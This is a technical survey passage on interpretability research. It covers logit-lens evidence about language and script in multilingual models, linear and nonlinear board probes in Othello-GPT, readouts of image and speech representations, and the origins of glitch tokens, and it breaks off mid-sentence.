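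The tokenizer affects how clearly a lens can show this. Gurgurov and colleagues used Llama 2 for their example because it has single tokens for Devanagari characters. Llama 3 splits these characters into bytes, which the lens displays as unreadable fragments, but it has single tokens for many Latin syllables. A count of readable words at each layer would therefore favor Latin script even if the model represented both scripts equally well.

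Interventions avoid this problem. The researchers took Hindi and Arabic sentences, each written in its usual script and in Latin letters, and computed a vector from the difference between the two versions. Adding it in one direction turned Russian, Greek, Thai and other outputs into Latin script in most cases, although the researchers used none of these languages to compute it. The opposite direction had no single target script, and pushed some Polish outputs towards Cyrillic, some Indonesian ones towards Thai and some French ones towards Arabic.

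In Llama 3.1 8B, they also found a few attention heads that strongly affect which script the model writes in. Replacing the outputs of five heads throughout generation changed the answer from Latin to Devanagari on all 70 test prompts, while replacing five random heads never did. When they switched off the ten most important heads, 20% of the answers that should have been in Devanagari came out in Latin script, and no Latin answers changed to Devanagari. Writing Devanagari seems to depend partly on a small set of heads, and the model tends to produce Latin script without them. The other 80% of answers stayed in Devanagari, so other mechanisms must also affect the script.

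When researchers compare English with Chinese, Hindi or Russian, Latin script could explain results that seem to be about English. Comparing English with German can help separate the effects of language and script because both use the Latin alphabet.

### Which versions of the claim survive

Under the logit lens, English words are easy to read from the middle layers of several models. The effect is strongest in models trained mainly on English and weakest in the most multilingual ones. It correctly describes where the hidden states lie relative to the unembedding, but it doesn't establish which language the model computes in. Other methods find less English in the same states, and a lens fitted on Chinese text can return Chinese words.

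There is better evidence that models have a default language and script for their output. Patching moved three models into English earlier than into most other languages, and the experiments on script found a similar asymmetry in favor of Latin letters. It is unclear how much of this default is specific to English. The default concerns how the model expresses an answer, so it could exist even if the model found the answer in a language-neutral form.

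Multilingual models also represent at least some content in a form shared across languages. The experiments that mixed Dutch and English states support this without using a lens, as do those that used patches to carry an answer from one language to another. Bayazit and colleagues cite patching experiments by Dumas and colleagues (2025) that partly separated a concept from its output language. English may still shape the shared content, because most of the training text was English.

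None of these experiments shows that a model translates a Chinese question into English words, reasons in them and translates back. Ambiguous English words could provide a more direct test. English uses "bank" for both a financial institution and the side of a river, while Chinese has separate words, 银行 and 河岸. If a model had to pass through the English word, a Chinese question about one meaning should sometimes activate the other, and more often than for pairs of concepts that also have separate words in English. Patching could then test whether that confusion affects the answer.

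## Othello-GPT: what the probe is asked to predict

In a board game, a short program can work out the correct position after every move, which gives researchers an independent check they don't have when asking which language a hidden state is in. Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) used this in *Emergent World Representations*, training a small transformer on Othello and probing it for the state of the board. Their probes seemed to show that the model represents the board nonlinearly. A later experiment with the same weights but different labels found a linear representation.

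### One token per square

Othello is played on an 8-by-8 board that starts with two black and two white discs in the center. Black moves first. Each new disc must trap a straight line of the opponent's discs between itself and another of the player's discs, and the trapped discs then change color. A player who can't make such a move has to pass.

Othello-GPT has eight layers, and its hidden states have 512 entries. Its vocabulary has 60 tokens, one for every square except the four in the center, where nobody can play. The model receives only a list of moves, not the board or the rules. The token for D3 is the same whether Black or White plays there, so the model has to infer the color from the order of moves and then account for any later flips.

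Li and colleagues trained one version of Othello-GPT on 20 million games of random legal moves. Its top prediction was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% for an untrained network. To rule out memorization, they picked one of the four possible opening moves and trained another model without any games that began with it. That model's error rate was 0.02% on games it had not seen.

### Black, white or empty

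For each square, Li and colleagues trained a probe to predict whether it was black, white or empty. Always answering "empty" would be wrong for about 53% of squares. Linear probes were wrong for 26.7–28.9% of squares on an untrained network and 20.4–23.1% on the model trained with random games, depending on the layer. Training therefore seemed to have added little that a linear probe could find.

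Nonlinear probes with one hidden layer had much lower error rates, of 1.7–11.3%. They were wrong about 26% of the time on the untrained network, so the probe's power alone doesn't explain their success on the trained model. Li and colleagues concluded that the representation appeared to be "nonlinear in an essential way".

They then tested whether the model uses what the probe detects. They chose one square to flip and adjusted the hidden state $h$ at the last move by gradient descent,

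$$h' = h-\alpha\,\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}(p(h),B')}{\partial h},$$

where $p$ is the nonlinear probe, $B'$ is the altered board and the loss $\mathcal{L}$ measures how far the probe's answer is from that board. They repeated the edit in the later layers, which would otherwise bring back information about the original board. If $N$ moves were legal on the altered board, they compared those moves with the model's top $N$ predictions and counted both missing and wrongly included moves.

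The edits reduced the average number of errors from 2.68 to 0.12 on boards that can occur in a legal game, and from 2.59 to 0.06 on boards that can't. This is strong evidence that the model uses information about the board to choose moves. But it doesn't show that the representation has to be nonlinear, because a nonlinear probe can also find a linear representation.

### Mine, theirs or empty

In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) used the weights that Li and colleagues had released. They labeled each disc by whether it belonged to the player about to move, rather than by its color. A black disc is "mine" on Black's turn and "theirs" on White's turn.

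| Probe | Labels | Accuracy at the best layer |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | Black, white, empty | 75.0% |
| Nonlinear | Black, white, empty | 98.7% |
| Linear | Mine, theirs, empty | 99.6% |

The new probes also made editing simpler. To change a disc on square $s$ from theirs to mine, Nanda and colleagues added a multiple of the probe's "mine" direction for that square at every layer:

$$h'=h+\alpha\,w_{s,\text{mine}}.$$

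This edit left an average of 0.10 errors in the predicted moves, compared with 0.12 for the gradient method and 2.72 without an edit. Adding the "empty" direction to erase a disc left 0.02 errors. Some attention heads attended only to the current player's earlier moves and others only to the opponent's, which is further evidence that the model computes the board in terms of current player and opponent.

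### How relabeling produces an exclusive-or

For an occupied square, let $m$ be 1 if the disc is mine and −1 if it is theirs, and let $t$ be 1 on Black's turn and −1 on White's. Suppose the hidden state contains both numbers.

| Player to move | $t$ | $m$ | Color of the disc |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 1 | 1 | Black |
| Black | 1 | −1 | White |
| White | −1 | 1 | White |
| White | −1 | −1 | Black |

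A linear probe for "mine" only has to read $m$. A linear probe for "black" would need a score $am+bt+k$ that is positive in the first and last rows and negative in the middle two. The first and last scores add up to $2k$, and so do the middle two, so $2k$ would have to be both positive and negative. No linear probe can therefore separate black from white in all four rows. The disc is white when exactly one of the statements "Black is to move" and "the disc is mine" is true, a function called exclusive-or.

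A nonlinear probe needs just two hidden units. If $\mathrm{ReLU}(x)$ is $x$ for positive numbers and zero otherwise, then

$$\mathrm{ReLU}(m+t)+\mathrm{ReLU}(-m-t)=|m+t|,$$

which is 2 for a black disc and 0 for a white one. A linear probe trained only on Black's turns would work too, because $t$ would always be 1 and the color would depend only on $m$.

The example also helps explain why the linear probes for black and white reached about 75% accuracy. An empty square is empty under either set of labels, so these probes can still identify it. If 47% of squares are empty, a probe that identifies all of them but is right about the color of discs only half the time has an accuracy of $0.47+0.53\times0.5$, or about 74%.

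The two sets of labels carry the same information once we know whose turn it is, but one can be easier to decode than the other. If the hidden state contained the color $c$ and the turn $t$ instead, a linear probe could decode "black", but decoding "mine" would require the product $ct$. The success of the new labels is therefore a finding about how this model represents the board.

Nanda and colleagues changed only the labels the probe predicts, from black and white to the current player's discs and the opponent's. The model's weights, hidden states and predicted moves stayed the same, and linear probes still did poorly with the old labels. It was a mistake to conclude from that poor result that the model had no linear representation of the board. The legal moves depend on which discs belong to the player about to move, although black and white may seem more natural to a spectator. The choice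 of label also matters when researchers probe number embeddings for remainders instead of size.

### How much a probe could learn without flips

A probe can score well using information that is obvious from the moves. *How High Is 0.6?* (Garg, 2026) compared the Othello probes with a baseline that uses who placed each disc and how long ago, but does not work out which discs flipped. When squares were labelled black, white or empty, the baseline was right for 80% of them and the linear probe for 74.5%. The baseline still reached 76% when restricted to a linear classifier. The linear probe's score with these labels is therefore no evidence that the model keeps track of flips.

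With the new labels, the baseline reached 81% and the linear probe reached 98.6%, so the probe closed about 92% of the gap between the baseline and perfect accuracy. The linear representation therefore includes the effects of flips as well as where discs were originally placed. A baseline that approximated flips would score higher and reduce the probe's advantage.

### A whole board or many local rules

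Sixty-four accurate probes let a researcher reconstruct the board, but they don't show that the model treats it as a single object. In *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*, Singh, Wen and colleagues (2025) looked for neurons whose activity depends on simple rules about a few squares. They fitted small decision trees to predict each neuron's activity from the board, the last move and the discs that move flipped. In the sixth layer, the trees explained more than 70% of the variance for 913 of 2,048 neurons. Many of these neurons respond to patterns that make a particular move legal, such as an empty square followed along a diagonal by an opponent's disc and then one of the current player's.

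To test the rules, Singh and colleagues switched off the neurons associated with one pattern. For 48 squares away from the center, the move's logit fell by an average of 1.85 when that pattern made the move legal, and by 0.68 when a different pattern did. Its probability fell below 1% of its original value in 7.7% of cases, versus 0.76% for the other pattern. These neurons contribute to the prediction, but the model usually has other ways to detect that the move is legal.

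Local rules can also help build the board representation in earlier layers. Singh and colleagues describe a second-layer neuron that responds when a player has just moved to A4 and discs occupy B4 and C4. The neuron then pushes the representation of B4, C4 and D4 towards "theirs". Other circuits update ownership across the whole board, so local rules can't fully explain how the model builds this representation.

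A linear representation makes such rules easy to compute. Let $e$, $o$ and $m$ each be 1 if the first square on a diagonal is empty, the second is theirs and the third is mine, and 0 otherwise. A single neuron can detect the pattern with

$$\mathrm{ReLU}(e+o+m-2),$$

which is 1 only if all three conditions hold. In terms of black and white, the model would need one version of the rule for Black's turns and another for White's. The linear finding is therefore compatible with a model that builds the board from local rules and then reads it a few squares at a time.

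The model may not always need the whole board. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025) reports that boards recovered from an Othello model were sometimes wrong but often had the same legal moves as the true board. Nanda and colleagues found that in the second half of the game, the logit lens often gave all the legal moves at an earlier layer than the one where the probes first had every square right. This was true even when they checked only the squares that made those moves legal. Yet editing the board late in the game changed the predictions as expected, with 0.112 errors compared with 1.988 without an edit, so the model may use a shorter method alongside the board.

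If a model's predictions depended only on the board, two move sequences that reached the same position with the same player to move would always give the same predictions. *From States to Dynamics* (Cao, Hindupur and Ba, 2026) cites earlier evidence that this holds for the version trained on random games but not for the version trained on championship games. Even in the random-game version, the total probability of illegal moves rises to 7.1% near the end of the game.

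### Changing the rules and the tokens

The linear result isn't specific to the original model, since *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) found that linear probes with the new labels worked even on a one-layer model. However, in *When Generative Models Act as Simulators*, Brodjian, Hobley and Perona (2026) trained the same architecture on simpler versions of the game and showed that a board can be decodable without being easy to edit.

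They scored a linear probe by how much it improved on always guessing each square's most common state, with 1 meaning perfect accuracy. They then used the probe to flip one disc and scored the new predictions on a scale from −1 (matching the original board) to 1 (matching the altered board).

| Rules | Probe on the moves alone | Probe on the model | Edit score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.792 | 0.975 | 0.82 |
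| Play next to one's own disc, with flips | 0.888 | 0.947 | 0.35 |
| Play next to one's own disc, no flips | 0.988 | 0.988 | −0.23 |
| Standard placement, no flips | 1.000 | 1.000 | −0.95 |

The edit scores in the middle two rows varied considerably between training runs, but probes were clearly most accurate in the two games where edits failed. In the last game, each square always receives the same color of disc, so the model never has to learn what would happen if the color were different. In standard Othello, edits worked best after the fourth and fifth layers and failed from the sixth onwards. This supports the view that the model gathers information into a board representation and then computes legal moves from it.

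In *MetaOthello*, Chawla, Hall and Lovato (2026) changed the encoding instead. They trained one model on ordinary Othello games and on games with the same rules but a scrambled assignment of tokens to squares. Probe directions for the same square in the two versions had a cosine similarity of about 0.03. After the researchers rotated one set of directions to match the other, the similarity rose to 0.98, compared with 0.68 for random directions aligned the same way.

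They also fitted a single rotation to the model's hidden states. When they applied it at any layer except the last while the model processed an ordinary game, the model's predictions were nearly perfect for the scrambled version. The model's representation of the board therefore doesn't depend on which token stands for which square. Both versions had one token per square, so we can't tell from this what would happen if the tokenizer split D3 into a letter and a number.

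Even with the right labels, a list of linear directions may not be the best description. There are 192 of them, one for each combination of 64 squares and three states. Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg (2026), in *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions*, replaced them with a vector $r_s$ for each square and a vector $f_c$ for each state. The score for state $c$ on square $s$ is

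$$r_s^\top B f_c,$$

where $B$ is a matrix computed linearly from the hidden state. With 52 numbers per square and two per state, this probe reached 99% accuracy using about 58% as many parameters as the separate linear probes. Compressing the linear probes to the same size without this structure gave only 85%.

The new probe also recovered some of the board's geometry, which the researchers had not supplied. About 60% of the vectors nearest to a square's vector belonged to adjacent squares on the board. Lee and colleagues don't claim that the model itself stores squares and states separately, because the same linear directions fit both descriptions.

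## Image patches inside a language model

A vision-language model, which describes images or answers questions about them, usually converts an image into vectors and puts them where word embeddings would otherwise go. Researchers can apply the same readouts to these vectors as to text. But an image has no tokens, unlike text or the moves in an Othello game, so researchers can't use a token to identify what each vector should represent.

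### From pixels to patch vectors

The image encoder is a separate network that developers have usually trained beforehand. It cuts the picture into small squares called patches and returns one vector for each. A common version of OpenAI's CLIP encoder splits a 336 × 336 pixel image into patches of 14 × 14 pixels, which gives 24 × 24 = 576 vectors. The encoder mixes information between patches, so the vector for one patch can also describe other parts of the image.

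A connector then converts each vector to the size that the language model expects. It can be a single matrix or a small MLP. If $v_i$ is the encoder's vector for patch $i$ and $c$ is the connector, the language model receives

$$[\,c(v_1),\dots,c(v_T),\;e_1,\dots,e_m\,],$$

where $e_1,\dots,e_m$ are the ordinary embeddings of the text.

The simplest setup freezes the encoder and the language model and trains only the connector. The model receives images with captions, and training raises the probability of each caption token. This objective doesn't require $c(v_i)$ to resemble the embedding of any word. The loss also excludes the model's predictions at the patch positions, which matters for lenses that rely on those predictions.

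### Comparing patches with words in sentences

The simplest readout compares a patch vector with every row of the embedding table and returns the tokens with the highest cosine similarity. *LATENTLENS* (Krojer, Nayak and colleagues, 2026) cites papers from 2021 and 2025 as evidence that this rarely gives interpretable words at the input. Other researchers have applied the logit lens to patches, but it tends to work only in later layers.

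Krojer and colleagues argue that both methods use the wrong vectors for comparison. An embedding represents a token before the model has processed any context, and an unembedding row represents a token the model might say next. Their method, LatentLens, uses hidden states of words in sentences instead. They ran about three million short image descriptions through each language model and stored hidden states from eight layers, with at most 20 examples of each token per layer. For a patch with hidden state $h$, the method finds the stored states $r$ with the highest

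$$\cos(h,r)=\frac{h\cdot r}{\lVert h\rVert\,\lVert r\rVert}$$

and returns the words and descriptions they came from. The stored state can come from a different layer than $h$. One patch of a building, for example, matched "stories" in "building with many stories".

A two-dimensional example shows how the readouts can disagree. Suppose the embedding of "clocks" is (1, 0), the embedding of the fragment "nav" is (0, 1), and the hidden state of "clocks" in a sentence is (1, 3) by layer 8. A patch vector of (1, 2) has a cosine similarity of 0.45 with the embedding of "clocks" and 0.89 with that of "nav", so the nearest-embedding readout returns the meaningless fragment "nav". The patch vector's similarity to the stored hidden state of "clocks" is 0.99, so LatentLens returns "clocks".

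### What the judge counted as interpretable

Since a patch has no correct word, Krojer and colleagues used GPT-5 as a judge. They gave it the image with a red box around the patch and its eight neighbors, a close-up of the box, and the top five words from one method. A patch counted as interpretable if at least one of the five words named something visible in the box, described a related idea, or named something elsewhere in the image.

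The researchers checked the judge against their own annotations of 1,020 cases. The judge agreed with the majority of annotators in 84.4% of them. Cohen's kappa corrects this for the agreement expected by chance,

$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e},$$

where $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ the chance agreement. The reported value of 0.68 implies that chance alone would give about 51%. The judge therefore applies the criterion much as the researchers do, but a lenient criterion would inflate both sets of ratings.

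On average across 15 vision-language models and all the layers tested, 68% of patches were interpretable with LatentLens, 32% with the nearest input embeddings and 24% with the logit lens. Nine of the models came from a controlled experiment that combined three frozen language models (OLMo 7B, Llama 3 8B and Qwen2 7B) with three encoders. The other six were existing models trained in various ways.

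The advantage was consistent, but the share of interpretable patches varied between models. LatentLens found 86% of patches interpretable in Molmo-7B-D but only 33–35% in Qwen2.5-VL-32B and LLaVA-NeXT-34B. Its abstract says that most patches are interpretable in every model and layer, which isn't true of the last two models.

The older view that patch vectors are seldom interpretable also depends on the language model. With nearest input embeddings, 34–62% of patches were interpretable in the OLMo models, compared with less than 20% in the Qwen2 models. With the logit lens, less than 25% were interpretable in the early layers of all nine controlled models, but 60–80% were interpretable in late layers of the OLMo models.

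### CLIP, SigLIP and DINOv2

CLIP and Google's SigLIP learn from pairs of images and captions, so their vectors might already be organized in a way that suits language, whereas Meta's DINOv2 learns from images alone. The table shows four of the nine controlled models. The first three numeric columns give the share of interpretable patches, and the last gives another AI judge's rating, from 1 to 10, of the model's captions.

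| Language model and encoder | Logit lens | Tuned lens | LatentLens | Caption rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 and SigLIP | 7.1% | 8.9% | 62.3% | 6.95 |
| Llama 3 and DINOv2 | 7.2% | 6.4% | 77.4% | 4.46 |
| Qwen2 and SigLIP | 10.8% | 7.4% | 74.3% | 6.77 |
| OLMo and CLIP | 34.3% | 25.2% | 72.3% | 6.60 |

DINOv2's patches were at least as interpretable as SigLIP's in Llama 3, so an encoder doesn't need to learn from text for its patches to match words. But the captions were much worse with DINOv2. The patches may have scored well partly because the judge scores a vague word as highly as a precise one. When an image contained printed text, LatentLens returned the printed words for a model with CLIP, but generic words such as "screenshot" for models with DINOv2.

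The tuned lens barely helped, even though Krojer and colleagues trained it on patch positions. It learns to match the model's final output at each position, but caption training sets no target for that output at patches. The logit lens has a related problem. On a patch showing the printed word "couch", it returned "potato", a plausible continuation, while LatentLens returned "couch".

### Why patches resemble the middle layers

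The patch vectors that enter a language model usually match text hidden states from its middle layers most closely, rather than those from its earliest layers, as one might expect. Krojer and colleagues call this the Mid-Layer Leap. In OLMo with SigLIP, most matches for input-layer patches come from layer 8. In Qwen2 with SigLIP, the matches come from layer 16 for patches at every layer. All six existing models show a similar jump. These layer numbers are approximate because the store of text hidden states covers only eight layers.

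By the middle layers, a language model has combined each word with its context, so "stories" in a sentence about a building has a different hidden state from "stories" in a sentence about books. The image encoder has already combined each patch with its context in a comparable way, and the language model then changes the patch vectors little. In the controlled models, the cosine similarity between patch vectors and their input vectors often stayed above 0.8 until the middle layers, while for text it often fell below 0.4 by layer 4.

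One reason is that patch vectors are often ten to a hundred times as long as text vectors. A block normalizes its input, so a longer hidden state doesn't make the block's output longer. If a block adds a vector of length 10 at right angles to a hidden state of length 100, it turns that state by only about 6 degrees. The same addition would turn a hidden state of length 1 by 84 degrees.

In *What Do Visual Tokens Really Encode?*, Fan, Tong and colleagues (2026) tested this by multiplying patch vectors by 0.01 before they entered the language model. The early layers then changed the patches much as they change text, and the model understood images less well. They also trained versions of LLaVA-1.5 7B in which patches skipped the early layers. The average benchmark score was 52.7 for the ordinary model, 53.3 when patches entered at layer 5 and 51.3 at layer 10. So the model doesn't need to process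 patches in its first few layers, as we would expect if patches arrive already resembling the vectors in later layers.

Neither experiment confirms which layer's hidden states the patches resemble most. Hidden states in the same layer often share a large average component, and a layer could provide many matches just because that component points in a similar direction to the patch vectors. Krojer and colleagues found no systematic sign that a few outlier entries dominate the similarities, but a shared average can be spread over many entries. Subtracting each layer's mean before computing the cosine similarities would test this more directly.

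### Encoder, connector or language model

At the input layer, the language model hasn't yet processed the patch, so any content in the vector comes from the encoder and the connector. The match with a word also depends on the language model, because it supplies the stored states. Krojer and colleagues varied the training of OLMo with CLIP to see which parts matter. The last column shows how many of the five best tokens, on average, the changed model shared with the original.

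| Change in training | Interpretable patches | Shared tokens |
|---|---|---|
| None | 72.3% | – |
| Different random seed | 72.7% | 2.5 |
| Connector is a single linear layer | 72.1% | 2.1 |
| Only the first sentence of each caption | 69.8% | 1.8 |
| Language model not frozen | 77.8% | 1.9 |
| Answering "top" or "bottom" instead of captioning | 38.1% | 0.0 |

The connector needs training, because only about 12% of patches were interpretable after 100 training steps, even though the encoder and language model were the same as at the end. But it doesn't need to be complicated, because a linear connector worked as well as an MLP. A linear connector can only rotate, stretch and combine the encoder's features, so most of the visual information must already be available in a fairly simple form in CLIP. Training a connector on an encoder with random weights would show how much readable content comes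 from the connector alone, but none of the nine models has such an encoder.

The training objective also matters. In the last row, the model only had to answer whether an object was in the top or bottom half of the image, and many fewer of its patches matched suitable words. The result therefore depends on a connector that learned to produce captions, and we can't attribute it to frozen language models and image encoders in general.

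Changing the random seed alone changed about half of the tokens. The new words were usually similar in meaning, so a patch's broad content seems to be stable across training runs, but the exact word, such as "building" or "facade", may not be.

Low readability under the logit lens also depends partly on training. Esmaeilkhani and Latecki (2026), in *Logit Lens Supervision for Patch-Level Explanations in Vision-Language Models*, added a term to the loss that rewards patches inside an object's bounding box for giving a high probability to the object's name under the logit lens,

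$$-\log p(\text{cat}\mid h_L),$$

and penalizes patches outside the box for doing the same. Fine-tuning with this term made the lens's maps of objects much sharper in LLaVA-1.5 and Qwen2.5-VL, and the models still answered questions about images as well as before. A blurred map from an ordinary model is therefore weak evidence that it can't recognize the object. After this fine-tuning, though, the lens reports something the model learned to display, so it is less useful as independent evidence of how the model works.

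### Does a larger pool make a match easier?

LatentLens searches millions of stored states, so it might find a suitable word by luck. Krojer and colleagues tested smaller pools of states on three of their models, averaging over four layers.

| Share of stored states used | Interpretable patches |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 58.4% |
| 1% | 67.3% |
| 10% | 72.5% |
| 100% | 71.6% |

Removing 99.9% of the pool lowered LatentLens's score by only 13 percentage points, so the pool's size explains little of the advantage over the other methods. Its content could explain more. The stored words all come from image descriptions and include 26,862 different tokens, while the nearest-embedding method searches the whole vocabulary, including pieces of code and word fragments. LatentLens also completes its fragments, turning "b", "elf" and "ry" into "belfry". Restricting the nearest-embedding method to the same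 tokens and completing its fragments would make the comparison fairer.

A random baseline would be even more informative, but Krojer and colleagues don't report results for randomly chosen descriptions. Words like "white" and "background" suit many photographs, and the judge accepts words that describe another part of the image. If a random word from the descriptions had a 20% chance of being acceptable, at least one of five would be acceptable in $1-0.8^5$, or 67%, of cases. The true chance for a single word may be far lower than 20%.

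The nearest substitutes for a random draw of words are the connector after 100 steps, at about 12%, and the model trained to answer "top" or "bottom", at 38%. An almost untrained connector might map every patch to the same few odd words and so score below chance. In the "top" or "bottom" model, the accepted words were mostly a few generic ones such as "upper", "background" and "outside". The 38% suggests that generic words can get a substantial score from this judge, but the captioning model's 72% is still much higher.

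Another possible baseline is how often the judge accepts words for patches that carry almost no information about the image, since those matches would mostly be coincidences. Fan and colleagues found that about 40% of the patch vectors in LLaVA-1.5 were nearly the same for every image. Removing the largest group of them, about 30% of all patches, raised the average benchmark score from 52.7 to 53.7, while removing the same number of other patches lowered it to 50.1. Most of these uninformative vectors become distinct from the rest in the last layers of CLIP, so they originate in the encoder.

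The scoring rule can change the result even more than the pool can. Fan and colleagues counted a patch inside an object's bounding box as readable only if the object's exact label was among the nearest input embeddings. About 2% of patches met this criterion at the input and about 10% after layer 7. The rule is too strict for many purposes, since a patch showing a dog's collar fails if the method returns "collar" instead of "dog". Because of this rule, the 2% and 68% figures measure different quantities.

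### Reading and editing patches through attention heads

A readout that needs no pool of descriptions gives similar results. In *Using OCR Heads to Verbalize Image Semantics*, Feucht, Krojer and colleagues (2026) printed random words on photographs and asked four vision-language models to transcribe them. They identified the attention heads whose outputs most favored the printed word. When they replaced the outputs of the top 10% with their averages, the models could no longer read. Doing the same to random late-layer heads had less effect.

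An attention head multiplies the state it attends to by a value matrix $W_V$ and the result by an output matrix $W_O$. Feucht and colleagues added these products over the selected heads,

$$M=\sum_{\text{heads}}W_O W_V,$$

and applied the unembedding to $Mh$ instead of $h$. Although they had chosen the heads for reading text, this lens returned "cloud" for a patch of clouds. It gave interpretable words from the input layer onwards. With the same kind of GPT-5 judge, it did about as well as LatentLens on three models and 40.5 percentage points better on LLaVA-NeXT-34B, one of the two models where LatentLens had done worst. Low scores in that model were therefore partly a failure of the readout.

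They also compared images with and without a given object. The highest probability assigned to the object's name at any patch separated the two groups almost perfectly. This is better evidence than a judge's approval, because a word that suits every photograph could win approval but would not separate the groups. Finding the object's location was harder. On a standard precision score from 0 to 1, the new lens scored 0.407 in Qwen3-VL-8B, compared with 0.374 for the ordinary logit lens and 0.302 for a lens built from random heads. A patch can hold information about the whole image, so a readable word may not describe the place it comes from.

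Krojer and colleagues didn't test whether the words from LatentLens affect what a model says. Feucht and colleagues did test their own lens, by reversing it. For a word $c$ with unembedding row $u_c$, they computed $v_c=M^{+}u_c$, where $M^{+}$ is an approximate inverse that ignores the weakest directions. To replace a tractor with a revolver, they changed every patch at every layer to

$$h'=h-\lambda v_{\text{tractor}}+\alpha\lambda v_{\text{revolver}},\qquad \lambda=\frac{h\cdot v_{\text{tractor}}}{\lVert v_{\text{tractor}}\rVert^2}.$$

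The factor $\lambda$ is near zero for patches without the tractor, so the edit leaves them almost unchanged. With $\alpha=4$, Qwen3-VL-8B described a surreal revolver modified to look like a classic car, with the wheels and license plate still present. In tests on 256 images, such edits worked better than edits that used the unembedding rows directly. The model therefore uses information along these directions when it describes an image. However, the edits needed a large $\alpha$. The encoder and language model in these models were also trained together, so the result may not extend to models with frozen parts.

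### Speech

Speech has an advantage over images for this kind of research because a transcript gives the correct word for each stretch of sound. *Interleaved Speech Language Models Latently Work In Text* (Sternberg, Maimon and Adi, 2026) studied models that receive speech as a sequence of sound units drawn from 500 types, each with its own token. These models have no connector. Because a sound unit isn't a written word, the researchers could test whether the written word appears in the hidden states.

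A word counted as found if it was among a method's top ten results at any layer and any position within the spoken word. Because this rule is generous, other words of similar frequency were scored in the same way as a baseline. In a model based on Llama 3.2 3B, a version of LatentLens found 40.3% of the words in natural speech, compared with 6.3% of the control words. The logit lens found 71.7% and a linear probe 89.4%, so LatentLens is not always the better readout. On synthesized speech, LatentLens found 68.1%, slightly more than the logit lens at 61.9%.

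The written words depend on both a language model pretrained on text and training sequences that switch between speech and text in the middle of a sentence. When a pretrained model was trained on these mixed sequences, the logit lens found 48.8% of words. It found 3.8% when speech and text stayed in separate sequences, and 2.2% when mixed training started from random weights. Too much mixed data also seemed to prevent the words from appearing, since a model with five-sixths of its training tokens in mixed sequences reached only 2.7%.

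*Transcribe, Translate, or Transliterate* (Ògúnrèmí, Manning and colleagues, 2025) studied speech models that do have an encoder and a connector. It looked up the input embeddings nearest to the connector's outputs, after subtracting the mean embedding. In two models with encoders from Whisper, OpenAI's speech recognizer, the nearest tokens were often English words related in meaning to the foreign speech. For the French "mort", one was "died". In Phi-4-Multimodal, the nearest tokens were more often fragments that sounded like the speech, such as "aris" and "ari" for "mari", French for "husband".

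Ògúnrèmí and colleagues suggest that the encoder is responsible, because Whisper learned to translate speech into English as well as transcribe it, while Phi-4's encoder learned only to transcribe. But the models also differ in their connectors, language models and training data. Training the same connector design and language model with each encoder, as Krojer's group did for images, would isolate the encoder's effect. The connector can also affect which tokens are nearest. *Bridging the Modality Gap* (2025) tested a speech recognizer whose connector maps sounds towards a limited set of learned vectors. Its nearest tokens were similar in meaning or sound to the transcript, whereas those from a baseline system were mostly irrelevant.

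Some newer models have no separate encoder, so the language model's own layers do the encoding. *Encoder-Free Multimodal LLMs Learn Implicit Encoders* (2026) compares Gemma-4 12B's hidden states for the same audio recordings paired with different text and images. Changing the text and image hardly affected the audio states in the first 12 of 48 layers and had most of its effect in later layers. A readout at layer 5 of such a model may therefore describe something closer to an audio encoder than to a language model.

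## Glitch tokens

A glitch token is in the tokenizer's vocabulary, but the model fails at tasks as simple as repeating its text, often because training put little useful information into the token's vector. Image patches are nearly the opposite case, since they enter a language model as vectors with no words attached.

### Strange tokens near the cluster centers

Rumbelow and Watkins (2023), in *SolidGoldMagikarp (plus, prompt generation)*, came across these tokens while developing a way to find inputs that make a model produce a chosen output. To see how GPT-2's embeddings were arranged, they grouped the embeddings into clusters and looked up the token nearest to each cluster's center. The same few strings kept appearing where they had expected words typical of each cluster, including " SolidGoldMagikarp", " TheNitromeFan" and "cloneembedreportprint". Most of these tokens didn't belong to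 the cluster whose center they were closest to.

The researchers first guessed that these tokens had the shortest embeddings, which was wrong. But many of them were close to the average of all 50,257 embeddings, which can explain why they kept appearing among the tokens closest to cluster centers. For example, the members of a cluster might all be at a distance of 1 from its center, in many different directions, while the center is at a distance of 0.5 from the overall average. A token at the overall average would then be closer to the center than any member of the cluster.

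GPT-3 uses the same tokenizer as GPT-2, so Rumbelow and Watkins asked GPT-3 models to repeat the strings. ChatGPT repeated " SolidGoldMagikarp" as "distribute" and " TheNitromeFan" as "182". An earlier GPT-3 model evaded the request, spelled out unrelated words, named a different glitch token or insulted the user. It sometimes gave different answers to the same prompt at temperature 0, a setting at which a model should always choose the most likely token. Rumbelow and Watkins suspected that several tokens had almost equal logits and that rounding errors determined which one the model chose.

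They then tested the whole vocabulary on this model and retested the failures on ChatGPT, which left 374 problematic tokens. They described about 133 as "truly weird" and 241 as "merely confused". The "merely confused" tokens were mostly word fragments, such as "ysics", which ChatGPT repeated as "physics".

### Why some embeddings are barely trained

Developers often build the tokenizer from different text than they use to train the model. Byte-pair encoding creates a token for any string that is frequent enough in the tokenizer's text, even if every occurrence comes from one website. " SolidGoldMagikarp" was a Reddit username, and *SolidGoldMagikarp III glitch token archaeology* traces several other glitch tokens to the code behind online shops. If the model's training data contains few such pages, the token stays in the vocabulary but rarely appears during training.

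Rumbelow and Watkins offered this only as a possible, partial explanation. The best evidence for it comes from *Fishing for Magikarp* (Land and Bartolo, 2024), which compared models that share a tokenizer but have different training data. GPT-J and Phi-2 both use GPT-2's tokenizer and had more under-trained tokens than GPT-2. The token " SolidGoldMagikarp" failed the paper's test in both models but was not among the confirmed failures in GPT-2. Land and Bartolo also found only 10 under-trained tokens in GPT-NeoX 20B, whose developers used the same dataset for the tokenizer and the model. They found 178 in OLMo, which has the same tokenizer but different training data.

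Byte-pair encoding can also produce under-trained tokens as a by-product. To build " TheNitromeFan", it first has to build " TheNitrome", which stays in the vocabulary. But whenever "Fan" follows, the tokenizer uses the longer token, so the shorter one rarely reaches the model.

What happens to the vectors of an unseen token depends on whether the model's embeddings are tied. In an untied model, the embedding $e_w$ receives no gradient if token $w$ never occurs in the input. It can still shrink because of weight decay, a common training penalty that multiplies weights by a number slightly below 1 at each step:

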